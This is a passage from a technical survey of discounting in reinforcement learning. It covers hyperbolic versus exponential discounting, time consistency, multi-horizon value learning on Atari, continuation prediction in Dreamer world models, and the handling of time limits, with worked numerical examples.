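For the other direction, suppose the weights at age s are not a multiple of the starting weights. Lattimore and Hutter first show that a consistent agent must give positive weight to the same future steps at both ages. The ratio d(t₂)/d(t₁) must then differ between the two ages for some steps t₁ and t₂. They construct an environment with only two options, a reward of r at t₁ or 1 at t₂, and set r halfway between the two ratios, so the agent prefers a different option at each age. For the resetting agent with k = 1, d(21)/d(20) is 0.955 at age 0 and 0.5 at age 20, so r is 0.727. At age 0 the agent prefers the reward of 1 at step 21, but at age 20 it prefers the immediate reward of 0.727.

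The theorem also explains why the updating agent is consistent. At age s it weights a reward at step t by S(t)/S(s), which is the starting weight S(t) multiplied by 1/S(s). This holds for any prior on the hazard and any distribution of deadlines, as long as survival is the agent's only evidence about them.

### Lifetimes, windows and growing horizons

The table applies the theorem to several discount functions, with steps and ages counted from 0.

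| Discounting | Weight at age s on a reward at step t | Consistent? | Patience as the agent ages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exponential | γ^(t−s) | Yes | Constant |
| Hyperbolic, resetting | 1/(1 + k(t − s)) | No | Constant |
| Hyperbolic, updating | (1 + ks)/(1 + kt) | Yes | Grows |
| Fixed lifetime m | 1 if t < m, otherwise 0 | Yes | Horizon shrinks |
| Sliding window H | 1 if t − s < H, otherwise 0 | No | Constant |
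| Power, β > 1 | (1 + t)^(−β) | Yes | Grows |

A fixed lifetime gives the same weights as a known deadline. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) gives its agents a fixed lifetime because this keeps their plans consistent. An agent with a sliding window always looks the same number of steps ahead, as if each step it took postponed its deadline by one step.

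A sliding window can make an agent put off a reward forever. In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, an agent can leave at any step and collect a single reward, which is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. With a window of two steps, the agent compares 1/2 now with 2/3 at the next step and decides to wait. At the next step it compares 2/3 with 3/4 and waits again. It always plans to leave one step later, so it never collects anything. At the first step, an exponential agent with γ = 0.9 values leaving at steps one to four at 0.500, 0.600, 0.608 and 0.583. It therefore plans to leave at the third step for a reward of 3/4, and it keeps to that plan.

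Game-playing programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead also have a sliding window. Lattimore and Hutter note that serious inconsistency seems rare in such programs, presumably because few strategic games have a reward structure like the one in their example.

With power discounting, the one-step discount factor rises with age. For β = 2, it is 0.25 at age 0, 0.84 at age 10 and 0.98 at age 100. The agent's effective horizon grows in proportion to its age, as Leike found, but its plans stay consistent because each weight is assigned to a fixed time step.

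Power weights are also the survival function under a gamma prior over the hazard rate with shape β and rate 1, so an undiscounting agent that starts with that prior makes the same choices as an agent that discounts with power weights. Telling both agents the true hazard rate would distinguish them, because only the undiscounting agent would change its weights.

A growing horizon can help an agent explore. In a bandit problem, an agent chooses repeatedly between options whose average payoffs it doesn't know. Lattimore and Hutter explain that a Bayesian agent with exponential discounting eventually stops exploring, because the benefit of knowing more would come too late to matter. It may then stay with an inferior option forever, in which case its total loss grows in proportion to time. Under certain conditions, a more farsighted discount function makes the average loss per step shrink towards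 zero.

A drawback of power weights is that some theoretical guarantees do not apply to them. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), which analyses a general learning agent that has no model of its environment, extends its results from exponential weights to consistent weights that decay faster than a geometric sequence. For these weights, the effective horizon has an upper bound that holds at every age. Power weights decay too slowly for the extension to cover them.

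### Nearly consistent discounting

Rounding errors could make an agent's weights slightly inconsistent, and so could a limit on how far ahead it can compute. Lattimore and Hutter prove that slight inconsistency causes only a small loss. They measure regret by the agent's weights at the start, as the difference in value between its best original plan and what it actually does when it follows its current preferences at each step. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, then

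regret ≤ ε + Σ Δₛ,

where Δₛ is the total absolute difference between the weights at ages s and s + 1, over the rewards still to come. The sum runs over ages up to the point after which even the best possible future is worth at most ε by the starting weights.

Suppose an agent discounts exponentially with γ = 0.9 but looks only N steps ahead. At each step, one new reward enters its calculation, with a small weight if N is large. For N = 50, the bound on regret is under 0.06, while the maximum return under the agent's starting weights is about 9.9. For N = 10, the bound is under 2.4 out of a possible 6.5, which is a much weaker guarantee.

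For the two-step window in the leaving example, each step forward brings in a reward with full weight. The bound is then 2, which is the most the agent could earn by its starting weights, so it guarantees nothing. Lattimore and Hutter also construct cases in which the regret nearly reaches the bound, so a general bound of this form can't be much better.

### Why the policy has to depend on time

A stationary policy generally can't carry out the updating agent's plan. Suppose an agent with k = 1 enters a room where it can take a reward of 1 immediately or wait one step for a reward of 1.1. It should take the immediate reward if it enters at step 0, but wait if it enters at step 20. A stationary policy picks its action from the room alone, so it makes the same choice in both cases, and one of those choices is wrong. It can carry out the plan if the time can be inferred from the state, for example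 in a task where the agent can reach each room at only one step.

Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, raise this objection against the method of Fedus and colleagues, which computes hyperbolically discounted values but chooses actions with a stationary policy. Such a policy pursues an objective that starts again at every step, so it may not be optimal for any fixed objective. Moghimi and colleagues make the values depend on time instead, and have tested the change on Atari games. With x for the state, because s here stands for age, their Bellman equation is

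Qₜ(x, a) = r(x, a) + [d(t+1)/d(t)] Σ p(x′ | x, a) maxₐ′ Qₜ₊₁(x′, a′).

The only differences from the ordinary equation are that the one-step discount factor changes with t and that each step has its own value function. If d is a survival function, this factor is the continuation probability that Mandal and colleagues use for episodes of random length.

In the choice between 1 at step 20 and 1.1 at step 21, the factor at step 20 is 21/22, so waiting is worth 1.1 × 21/22 = 1.05. This is more than 1, so the value at step 20 is 1.05. At step 19 the factor is 20/21, which gives a value of 1.00. Repeating the calculation back to step 0 gives 0.050, the value the agent used to make its original plan.

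This calculation starts from the last step, so the task must have one. In an endless task, the hyperbolic one-step factor approaches 1, and the Bellman equation loses the contraction property that guarantees a unique solution under exponential discounting. Moghimi and colleagues therefore assume a known final step for their main results. For endless tasks, they suggest capping the one-step factor below 1. With k = 1 and a cap of 0.99, the weights follow the hyperbola for about the first hundred steps and are exponential after that. The plan stays consistent because each weight is still tied to a fixed step.

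### The continuous-time version

Schultheis and colleagues derive the corresponding equation for continuous time. They define the value of state x at time t as the largest expected reward from then on, with a reward at a later time τ weighted by S(τ)/S(t). Dividing by S(t) is what updates the agent's belief after it has survived to t. The result is a form of the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, the continuous-time counterpart of the Bellman equation:

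h(t) V(x, t) = maxᵤ [ R(x, u, t) + ∂V/∂t + Dᵤ V(x, t) ].

Here R is the reward per unit of time for action u, and Dᵤ V is the expected rate at which the value changes as the action and random disturbances move the state. The left-hand side is the value the agent expects to lose per unit of time through termination. If the hazard is constant and the task doesn't change, ∂V/∂t is zero and the best action depends only on the state. Under the gamma prior, h(t) is α/(β + t), which falls with time, so the best action can change even if the state doesn't.

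They solve the equation approximately with a neural network that takes the state and the time as inputs. Training picks random states and times and adjusts the network to reduce the difference between the two sides of the equation. The method needs a known model of the environment and a finite set of actions.

They tried the method on two simulated problems, using a gamma prior with shape above 1 to keep the values finite. In the first, an agent receives a steady income and can spend it for immediate reward or invest it for later interest. It spends at first, when termination may be likely, and invests once it has survived long enough to expect a low hazard. In the second, an agent on a line can go to a small reward nearby or a large one further away. It goes to the small reward, stays for a while, and then crosses to the large one. Under exponential discounting, the agent's values and policy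 didn't change with time in either problem.

Schultheis and colleagues call these switches preference reversals, but the agent planned them from the start. Its preference between two rewards has not changed merely because both came nearer. Moghimi and colleagues also use the term loosely. In their simulation, an investor can buy one goal halfway through and another, worth twice as much, at the end. A risk-neutral investor with hyperbolic discounting is much more likely to achieve the early goal than one with exponential discounting. The two investors have different plans, but neither changes its plan over time.

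The method of Schultheis and colleagues can also be used to infer a discount function from behaviour. When an agent switches from one action to another, the two must be equally good at that moment, so each switch gives an indifference point. They tested this on noisy switching times from simulated agents with known rewards, and the fitting error was low near the true parameters of the discount function. The inference assumes that the agent follows the optimal time-dependent policy. A resetting agent does not, so the parameters fitted to its switches could be wrong even if its discount curve were exactly hyperbolic at every step.

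## Learning values at several discount factors at once

An agent can approximate hyperbolic discounting with ordinary Q-learning. Fedus and colleagues have the agent learn several value functions for the same rewards, each with its own constant γ, and add them with fixed weights. This works because a hyperbolic discount curve is an average of exponential curves. With fixed weights, the agent restarts its discount curve at every step, so its preferences can reverse. Moghimi and colleagues correct this by letting the weights change as time passes.

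### From exponential values to a hyperbolic value

For a fixed policy, the value of an action under a discount factor γ is Q_γ = Σ γᵗ E[rₜ], where E[rₜ] is the expected reward t steps ahead. Suppose that a discount function is a weighted average of exponential curves, d(t) = ∫ w(γ) γᵗ dγ. Then, as long as the sums are finite,

Σ d(t) E[rₜ] = ∫ w(γ) Q_γ dγ.

The value under d is the same weighted average of the exponential values. An agent that has learned Q_γ for every γ can therefore compute the value under d without further learning.

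For the hyperbola, Fedus and colleagues use the integral of a power. With u running from 0 to 1,

∫ u^(kt) du = 1/(1 + kt).

Each u corresponds to a value function with discount factor γ = u^k, and all values of u are weighted equally. If k = 1, the discount curves average to 1/2 at one step and 1/3 at two steps. If k = 0.05, then u = 0.5 corresponds to γ = 0.966. In terms of γ, the weights are w(γ) = (1/k)γ^(1/k − 1). This is Sozou's exponential prior on the hazard λ, rewritten using γ = e^(−λ). Other priors on a constant hazard give other weights, so the method can also produce the discount functions that those priors imply.

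An agent can learn only finitely many value functions, so the integral becomes a sum:

1. The designer chooses k, the number of discount factors m, and an upper limit γ_max for them.
2. The designer sets uᵢ = 1 − bⁱ for i = 0, 1, …, m − 1, with b chosen so that the last interval ends at γ_max. These points lie closer together near 1. Value function i has discount factor γᵢ = uᵢ^k and weight uᵢ₊₁ − uᵢ.
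3. A neural network turns the current state into a shared internal representation, from which a small output layer for each γᵢ estimates the values of all actions. Each estimate learns from a target made of the reward plus γᵢ times its own estimate for the next state.
4. The agent adds the estimates with their weights and takes the action with the highest total.

The identity holds only if all the value functions describe the same policy. If each function's target used the next action with the highest value under that function, each would describe a different policy, and the sum might not be the value of any of those policies. The algorithm of Moghimi and colleagues avoids this by choosing the next action from the combined value and using that action in every target.

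### Where the finite sum is hyperbolic

The finite sum follows the hyperbola only over a middle range of delays. The table shows this for the settings that Moghimi and colleagues used on Atari games, with k = 0.05, ten discount factors and γ_max = 0.999. The weights in the third column are calculated from their formulas and rescaled so that d(0) = 1.

| Delay in steps | Hyperbola | Sum of ten exponentials | Sum divided by hyperbola |
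| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.952 | 0.649 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.667 | 0.502 | 0.75 |
| 50 | 0.286 | 0.222 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.167 | 0.122 | 0.73 |
| 500 | 0.038 | 0.017 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 0.020 | 0.005 | 0.24 |

For delays between about 10 and 100 steps, the sum stays near three quarters of the hyperbola's value, so an agent choosing between two rewards in this range behaves almost hyperbolically.

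The sum falls too fast at short delays. The smallest of the ten discount factors is 0, so its value function, which has a third of the total weight, counts only the immediate reward. Delaying an immediate reward by one step therefore lowers its value by 35 per cent, compared with 5 per cent under the hyperbola. More discount factors would reduce this error.

At long delays, the curves with smaller γ have died away and the one with the largest γ dominates. The one-step discount factor approaches this largest γ, about 0.9985 here, whereas that of a true hyperbola approaches 1. Adding more discount factors below the same limit doesn't remove this difference. Moghimi and colleagues show that even infinitely many discount factors up to γ_max would give the weights

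d(t) = γ_maxᵗ/(1 + kt),

which are close to hyperbolic at first and nearly exponential in the end. The limit on γ has a benefit too, since it keeps the values finite in an endless task.

### Pathworld

Fedus and colleagues first tested the method in Pathworld, a small environment where the agent chooses once among several paths. Path i has i² steps and a reward of i at its end, so longer paths give larger rewards but expose the agent to more risk. The agent trained with hyperbolic discounting and no hazard. In the test, each episode had a hazard drawn from an exponential prior with mean k = 0.05, and rewards were undiscounted.

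The true value of path i is i/(1 + 0.05i²). When the agent used the correct k, the mean squared error of its estimates, averaged over the paths, was 0.002. Agents with a single discount factor had errors between 0.566 and 2.809.

An agent with the wrong k can still do better than one with the best single discount factor, but its error can also be much larger. The error was 0.493 with k = 0.1, 0.814 with k = 0.025 and 1.281 with k = 0.2, compared with 0.566 for the best single discount factor. Lowering the largest γ from 0.999 to 0.99 also raised the error of the agent with the correct k from 0.002 to 0.233.

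In another test, the agent lost most of its advantage over the best single discount factor when the hazard came from a uniform distribution with the same mean but the agent still assumed an exponential one. Its error was 0.235, compared with 0.266 for the best single factor, γ = 0.975.

Agents with lower error also did not necessarily choose better paths. With the exponential prior, an agent with γ = 0.975 still picked a best path. By the formula for the true value, paths 4 and 5 tie for best at 2.22, and this agent prefers path 4, which it overvalues at 2.67. If the best paths were closed, its errors would lead it to choose a worse path. For example, between paths 2 and 8, it would choose path 2, which it values at 1.81 against 1.58, although path 8 has the higher true value, 1.90 against 1.67.

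Pathworld can't test time consistency, because the agent has no later opportunity to change its mind.

### Atari games

Fedus and colleagues then added the method to Rainbow, a strong variant of deep Q-learning, and trained the resulting hyperbolic agent on 19 randomly chosen Atari games, with three runs per game. The agent scored higher than Rainbow in 14 of the 19 games.

Unlike Rainbow, this agent learned values at ten discount factors and acted on their hyperbolic sum. A second agent, trained to separate the effects of these two changes, learned all ten value functions but acted only on the one with the largest γ. It did nearly as well on the 19 games, with no significant difference between the two agents. The paper therefore credits the gains to learning many horizons. Predicting rewards over several horizons is an auxiliary task, an extra prediction problem that can improve the network's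 shared representation even if the agent never acts on the predictions.

The extra task does not help in every game. In the full table of 60 games, the agent that acted on the largest γ scored higher than Rainbow in 39, lower in 18 and the same in 3. The score rose from about 11,800 to 65,000 in Seaquest but fell from about 21,600 to 900 in Private Eye.

Atari was also a poor test of hyperbolic discounting. Fedus and colleagues expect hyperbolic discounting to help most when a hidden hazard changes from episode to episode, and the games have no such hazard. The settings they list for the multi-horizon agents are k = 0.01 and a largest γ of 0.99. If the hyperbolic agent used them too, each of its value functions discounted at least as steeply as 0.99ᵗ, and so did their sum. It would then have been less patient at every delay than the agent that acted on the largest γ. By the cut-off formula,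 its weight at 100 steps would be about 0.18, compared with 0.37 for γ = 0.99 and 0.5 for a true hyperbola.

### Weights that change with elapsed time

An agent that combines several discount factors with fixed weights can abandon its own plan. Suppose it gives equal weight to γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, and can have a reward of 1 at step 5 or 1.3 at step 6. At the start, the smaller reward is worth 0.311 and the larger 0.356, so the agent plans to wait. At step 5 it can take the 1 immediately. Because the weights are still equal, its one-step discount factor is the average of 0.5 and 0.9, so it values the larger reward at 1.3 × 0.7 = 0.91 and takes the smaller one.

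Moghimi and colleagues replace each fixed weight vᵢ after t steps with

vᵢ(t) = vᵢγᵢᵗ / Σ vⱼγⱼᵗ.

In the example, the weight on γ = 0.5 falls from 0.5 to 0.05 by step 5, which raises the one-step discount factor to 0.88. The larger reward is then worth 1.14, so the agent waits for it as planned.

The formula is Bayes' rule, where γᵢ is the probability of surviving each step in environment i and vᵢ is the prior probability of being in that environment. In the example, the agent initially considers a risk of 50 per cent per step and a risk of 10 per cent per step equally likely. After it survives five steps, the odds are about 19 to 1 in favour of the lower risk. The same updating made the hyperbolic agent with an unknown hazard time-consistent, and here it is applied to a finite list of hazards.

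The new weights also satisfy the time-dependent Bellman equation. Each value function obeys Qᵢ = r + γᵢQᵢ′, where Qᵢ′ is its expected value at the next step under the shared policy. Adding these equations with the weights vᵢ(t) gives r + Σ vᵢ(t)γᵢQᵢ′. Since vᵢ(t)γᵢ = [d(t+1)/d(t)] vᵢ(t+1), this becomes

Σ vᵢ(t)Qᵢ = r + [d(t+1)/d(t)] Σ vᵢ(t+1)Qᵢ′.

With fixed weights, no such equation holds in general.

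In the Atari settings of Moghimi and colleagues, the largest discount factor starts with about 1 per cent of the weight and has 7 per cent after 100 steps and 46 per cent after 1,000. If the weights are interpreted as beliefs, the agent is growing more confident that the environment is as safe as the prior allows. An agent that knows it will survive but prefers the discount function d(t), with its weights tied to fixed steps, would make the same choices.

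### Tests of the corrected agent

Moghimi and colleagues compared the corrected agent with several others on 50 Atari games, with three runs per game and 40 million frames per run. The network takes elapsed time as an extra input. The mean improvement over the original fixed-weight version was 39.89 per cent.

| Compared with | Games in which the corrected agent scored higher | Median improvement | Did the other agent see the time? |
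| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed hyperbolic weights | 39 of 50 | 18.14% | No |
| Fixed hyperbolic weights, with time input | 33 of 50 | 8.02% | Yes |
| One value function, γ = 0.99 | 40 of 50 | 51.3% | No |
| Ten value functions, acting on the largest γ | 36 of 50 | 17.0% | No |

The second row gives the cleanest comparison because its two agents differ only in whether their weights change. Its median improvement is less than half that of the first row, which suggests that seeing the time accounted for a good part of the original gain. The mean improvement also falls, to 15.73 per cent.

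Even this comparison doesn't show that consistency raised the scores. Unlike the fixed-weight agent, the corrected agent grows more patient as an episode goes on, and patience improves Atari scores whether or not it is consistent. The coarse sum may also have lowered the fixed-weight agent's scores. By the formula for the weights, that agent applies a factor of 0.65 between the current step and the next throughout the episode, while the corrected agent does so only at the start and applies 0.97 from step 1. Repeating the comparison with many more discount factors would show how much of the gain depends on the coarseness of the sum.

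The corrected agent's advantage over the exponential agents is larger than any that Fedus and colleagues found for acting hyperbolically. But neither exponential agent received the time as an input, so the comparisons mix the effect of the discount function with the effect of that input. The agent with a single value function also had a shorter horizon and no auxiliary task. A fairer baseline would be an exponential agent with ten value functions, the time as an input and a well-chosen γ.

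All these experiments clip rewards, limiting their size to keep training stable. Moghimi and colleagues left out five particularly hard games and used a fifth of the usual 200 million frames, and they do not claim state-of-the-art scores. The extra value functions added less than 5 per cent to the training time, so the added training time is not a major obstacle to a larger test.

### Non-exponential discounting in actor-critic methods

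The agents described so far choose actions by comparing value estimates. Actor-critic methods instead train a policy directly, and use a value function, the critic, to estimate each action's advantage, which is how much better the action turned out than expected. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) introduced the standard way to calculate advantages. *Generalized advantage estimation* averages estimates made over different numbers of future steps, and its usual formula requires a constant γ.

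Kwiatkowski, Kalogeiton and colleagues (2023), in *UGAE*, extend it to any discount function. Let r(j) be the reward j steps ahead and V(j) the critic's value for the state reached then. Their estimate over n steps is

d(0)r(0) + d(1)r(1) + … + d(n−1)r(n−1) + d(n)V(n) − V(0).

The method averages these estimates over all n, with weights that shrink by a constant factor for each additional step. If d(t) = γᵗ, this gives the standard result.

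With any non-exponential discount function, the estimate has an extra bias because the critic restarts the discount curve at the state where it takes over. Suppose d is hyperbolic with k = 0.05 and a reward arrives in 20 steps. The reward's weight should be d(20) = 0.5, but if a perfect critic takes over after 10 steps, the weight is d(10) × d(10) = 0.444. Only exponential discounting satisfies d(n + t) = d(n) × d(t) at all delays, so the agent's effective discount function can differ from the one its designer chose even when the critic has no error.

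Kwiatkowski and colleagues prove that this extra bias stays finite in endless tasks if the discount weights have a finite sum. Hyperbolic weights meet this condition only if the designer cuts them off at some point. Monte Carlo estimation, which uses only the rewards that actually followed, avoids the bias but makes the estimates noisier. The researchers report that agents trained with their method outperformed Monte Carlo versions on standard benchmarks, so the reduction in noise was apparently worth the bias. However, higher scores don't show that the agents' choices followed the intended discount curve.

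They also propose a family of discount functions that average over all values of γ between 0 and 1, weighted by a beta distribution. Exponential and hyperbolic discounting are special cases, so a designer can move gradually from one to the other. The computation for the new estimate grows with the square of the episode's length rather than in proportion to it, but cutting off the discount function at a fixed delay removes this difference.

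### Weights that adapt to the state

All these methods require a designer to choose the weights. In *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026) have the agent learn them instead. Their agent keeps a table of values for each of ten discount factors between 0.5 and 1. A small network takes the current state as input and assigns each table a positive weight, with the weights adding up to 1.

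The network learns from the undiscounted Bellman equation. If the combined value of the current state and action differs from the reward plus the combined value at the next step, the network adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. The agent therefore aims to maximize the total reward of the episode, and discounts only as much as discounting improves the fit.

The agent trained on three grid tasks in sequence, with ten runs and 4,000 episodes per task. In the first, the agent collects 40 small rewards. In the second, it reaches a distant goal worth 40 points while avoiding lava. In the third, it has to collect a jackpot of 36 points before a time limit, and can then gather eight rewards of half a point each. For agents trained with a single discount factor γ on each task, the best horizons, calculated as 1/(1 − γ), were 16 to 32 steps for the first task, 32 to 512 for the second and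 about 128 for the third.

The adaptive agent scored between 36 and 40 points in all runs and always learned to collect the jackpot, but it collected the small rewards afterwards less reliably. In the first task, it put most of its weight on discount factors that had worked well alone, and in the second it did so in all but two runs. In the third, it favoured poorer ones in five runs. Samiei and colleagues also reset the exploration and learning rates at each change of task, with a different initial learning rate for each task, so the agent did not have to adapt entirely by itself.

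The theoretical argument that the network will find the best horizon assumes that the value function for that horizon fits the undiscounted Bellman equation best. This is doubtful when γ = 1 is among the options. A fully learned value function with γ = 1 satisfies the equation exactly, so training would favour a lower γ only while the estimates contain errors. The learned discounting would then result from estimation error rather than from a preference for earlier rewards or a belief about survival.

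Because the weights depend on the state and not on elapsed time, the method does not guarantee that the agent's plans stay consistent. The weights can differ between two states, so the agent may reconsider its plan when it moves from one to the other.

### Earlier models and dopamine neurons

The idea of combining discount factors came from models of animal behaviour. As Fedus and colleagues recount, Zeb Kurth-Nelson and David Redish proposed in 2009 that an animal's choice is the combined vote of many small agents, called µAgents, each with its own exponential discount factor. In simulations of an experiment that adjusts the delay of a reward until an animal is indifferent, the votes approximately reproduced hyperbolic discounting. Fedus and colleagues instead take a weighted average of the values learned at each discount factor before the agent chooses.

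The activity of dopamine neurons in the brain resembles the error signal that trains a value function. Samiei and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, one led by Paul Masset and the other by Margarida Sousa, as evidence that different dopamine neurons encode value with different discount factors. A range of discount factors could produce hyperbolic choices, but the shape of the discount curve depends on how the brain weights them. Whether the choices are consistent over time depends on whether those weights change as the animal waits.

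## Learned continuation probabilities and adapted discount factors

The agents in the previous section combine discount factors that a designer chose in advance. Other agents learn their discount factors. Some predict at each step whether the episode will continue and multiply γ by that probability, and others adjust γ during training to improve their learning. Time limits can add an unintended discount if an agent treats the cutoff as a real ending, because it then learns a risk of termination that doesn't exist.

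### Predicting whether an episode continues

A world model is a neural network that predicts how an environment will respond to actions, so that an agent can train on imagined episodes. The model also has to predict when episodes end, because otherwise the agent would learn to expect rewards that it might not reach before a real episode ends.

Silver, van Hasselt and colleagues (2016), in *The Predictron*, gave each step of their model its own discount. The return is then

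r₁ + γ₁r₂ + γ₁γ₂r₃ + …,

where γ₁ is the discount on the first transition, γ₂ the discount on the second, and so on. They note that such a discount can represent the probability that the episode doesn't end at that transition.

The Predictron's internal discounts need not have this meaning. Training adjusts them only to make the final value estimate accurate, and an internal step need not correspond to a step of the environment. An internal discount of 0.8 could reflect a 20 per cent risk of termination, several steps of ordinary discounting or a correction for a poor estimate. On random mazes and a simulated game of pool, versions with learned internal rewards and discounts predicted much better than versions with the rewards fixed at 0 and the discounts at 1. Since the comparison changed both, it doesn't show how much the discounts contributed.

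The Dreamer agents, developed by Danijar Hafner and others, use a world model to train a policy, called the actor, and a critic. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) introduced the second version, DreamerV2, whose world model also learns to predict a discount. The training target is 0.999 at ordinary steps and 0 at the last step of an episode, so the best prediction is the discount factor γ = 0.999 times the probability that the episode continues.

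DreamerV3, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, introduced, keeps the two apart. Its model predicts only whether the episode continues, and the agent then multiplies by γ = 0.997. If cᵢ is the predicted probability that the episode continues after step i, the weight on an imagined reward t steps ahead is

γᵗ × c₀ × c₁ × … × cₜ₋₁.

The rule-of-thumb horizon is 333 steps with no predicted risk and 77 steps with a predicted risk of 1 per cent per step. Small prediction errors can therefore shorten the horizon substantially. If the environment is safe but the model predicts a risk of 0.5 per cent per step, the horizon falls to 125 steps.

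An observer with access to the model can separate causes of discounting that the agent's choices alone would not reveal. The discount factor γ is a setting, and the predictions cᵢ are the agent's estimates of the probability that the episode will continue. Comparing these estimates with how often episodes end shows their error.

These weights depend on the path as well as on the delay. In the five-room corridor, suppose that one of the moves on the way to the last room has a 20 per cent chance of ending the episode. With γ = 0.997 and accurate predictions, the reward of 10, four steps away, has a weight of 0.790, compared with 0.988 on a safe path. An observer who measured 0.790 at the side door and assumed a constant discount factor would estimate that factor at 0.943 per step and wrongly apply it to safe paths too.

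Endings are rare in the training data, which can bias the predictions. DreamerV2's model learns from sequences of 50 steps. An episode of 1,000 steps contains 951 such sequences, and only one includes the last step. If sequences were drawn uniformly, a predictor with no other sign of the ending would underestimate its probability by a factor of nearly 50. Hafner and colleagues instead draw the starting point from the whole episode and move it back if the sequence would run past the end. About 5 per cent of sequences then include the last step, so it makes up one in 1,000 training steps, as it does in the episode.

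The imagined sequences are also short: 15 steps in DreamerV2 and 16 in DreamerV3. With γ = 0.997 and no predicted risk of termination, 95 per cent of the total discount weight lies beyond 16 steps, where rewards are covered only by the critic's value estimate.

In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) kept the same form of return for Dreamer 4, with γ = 0.997 and a flag for states that don't end the episode. They trained the agent on recordings of people playing Minecraft, and it obtained diamonds in 0.7 per cent of its hour-long test episodes. Experienced human players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions, to find a diamond. At γ = 0.997, a reward that far away has a weight of about 10⁻³¹. Dreamer 4 can still find diamonds because a fixed sequence of prompts guides it through intermediate tasks, each with its own reward, so its success doesn't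 show that it plans 20 minutes ahead.

DreamerV2 reached human-level performance on 55 Atari games, and DreamerV3 outperformed specialised algorithms across more than 150 tasks. These results are for whole agents, so they don't measure the benefit of predicting continuation. Predicted endings also have uses outside training. *DreamTest* (2026) adapts Dreamer's world model to generate episodes in which a trained agent might fail, so testers can search for failures without running the real environment.

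### When the risk lasts for the whole episode

Suppose half of all episodes continue with probability 0.99 per step and half with probability 0.90, and the agent cannot tell from its observations which kind it is in. The true probability of surviving 50 steps is the average of 0.99⁵⁰ and 0.90⁵⁰, which is 0.305.

A model without memory makes the same prediction at every step. If it uses the average of the two probabilities, 0.945, it predicts a 50-step survival probability of 0.945⁵⁰, or about 0.059. This is too low because averaging the probabilities before multiplying them treats each step as a new draw between the two kinds of episode, so no episode stays safe for long.

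The size and direction of the error depend on the training data. Safe episodes last 100 steps on average and risky ones 10, so the data for a model trained on all recorded steps contain ten times as many steps from safe episodes. The model's best constant prediction of the continuation probability is about 0.982, which overestimates the chance of an episode surviving short delays and underestimates it beyond about 83 steps.

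| Delay in steps | True survival | Constant prediction of 0.945 | Constant prediction of 0.982 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.945 | 0.945 | 0.982 |
| 10 | 0.627 | 0.568 | 0.832 |
| 50 | 0.305 | 0.059 | 0.400 |
| 100 | 0.183 | 0.003 | 0.160 |
| 200 | 0.067 | 0.00001 | 0.025 |

Both constant predictions give exponential curves, but a mixture of hazards does not.

A model that tracks how long the episode has lasted can correct the error. Each step survived multiplies the odds of being in a safe episode by 0.99/0.90, or 1.1. The predicted continuation probability should therefore rise from 0.945 at the start to 0.965 after 10 steps, 0.978 after 20 and 0.989 after 50. The product of the first 50 predictions is 0.305, the correct probability of surviving 50 steps. The same updating keeps the hyperbolic agent's plans consistent, but here the model would learn it from data.

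DreamerV2 and DreamerV3 use models that pass a summary of the past from step to step. The continuation predictor, actor and critic all receive this summary, so both the predicted continuation probabilities and the agent's choices can depend on how long the agent has survived.

A limited memory may still be too short if the risks are small. Dreamer 4's model has a context of 192 frames, or 9.6 seconds of Minecraft, which would be ample for telling apart continuation probabilities of 0.99 and 0.90. But if the candidates were 0.999 and 0.998, and equally likely at the start, surviving 192 steps would raise the odds in favor of 0.999 to only 1.2 to 1, whereas surviving 2,000 steps would raise them to 7.4 to 1. A model that had access to only the last 192 frames would miss most of this evidence unless those frames showed how long the episode had lasted.

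### Time limits and interrupted episodes

Researchers often stop an episode after a fixed number of steps, either because the task ends then, like a timed match, or only because they want to restart the agent somewhere else to give it more varied experience. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the two cases need different training targets.

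The agent needs the remaining time as an input if the task itself ends. If the episode is only interrupted, further rewards would have been available, so the target should still include the estimated value of the last state. Pardo and colleagues call including this value *partial-episode bootstrapping*.

An agent that doesn't observe the remaining time and treats every time limit as termination gets conflicting targets for the same state. The target is r + γV(s′) when the episode continues and r when it reaches the time limit. The agent learns the average of these targets, so if a fraction q of the steps from a state reach the time limit, it effectively discounts the next state's value by γ(1 − q).

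Pardo and colleagues show this in a small grid with goals worth 50 and 20 in opposite corners. Each move costs 1, staying put costs nothing, and an episode lasts at most three steps. The agent trains with γ = 0.99. For cells not next to a goal, a third of the steps hit the time limit, so the effective factor is 0.66. The table shows the resulting values of moving towards the larger goal, or of staying put if that is better.

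| Moves to the larger goal | Clock visible, three steps left | Clock hidden | Time limit treated as an interruption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 49 | 49 | 49 |
| 2 | 47.5 | 31.3 | 47.5 |
| 3 | 46.0 | 19.7 | 46.0 |
| 4 | 0 | 12.0 | 44.6 |
| 6 | 0 | 3.6 | 41.7 |

An agent that can't observe the remaining time undervalues goals it can reach in time and overvalues goals it can't. It always heads for the closest goal, even when it has too little time to get there. Two moves from the smaller goal and six from the larger one, it values the smaller at 11.5 and the larger at 3.6. An agent that treats the time limit as an interruption values them at 17.8 and 41.7, and goes to the larger one. Both agents train with the same discount, so the first agent's apparent impatience comes from wrong value estimates. These estimates are wrong because the training targets mix cases where the episode times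 out with cases where it continues.

The apparent risk also depends on the agent's own behaviour. An agent that stays in its starting state for a whole episode of T steps sees a termination risk of 1/T there, and one that leaves immediately sees none. Recorded experience therefore goes out of date as the policy changes. In a grid task with a limit of 200 steps, Q-learning got much worse as its store of past experience grew. With partial-episode bootstrapping, the size of the store made almost no difference.

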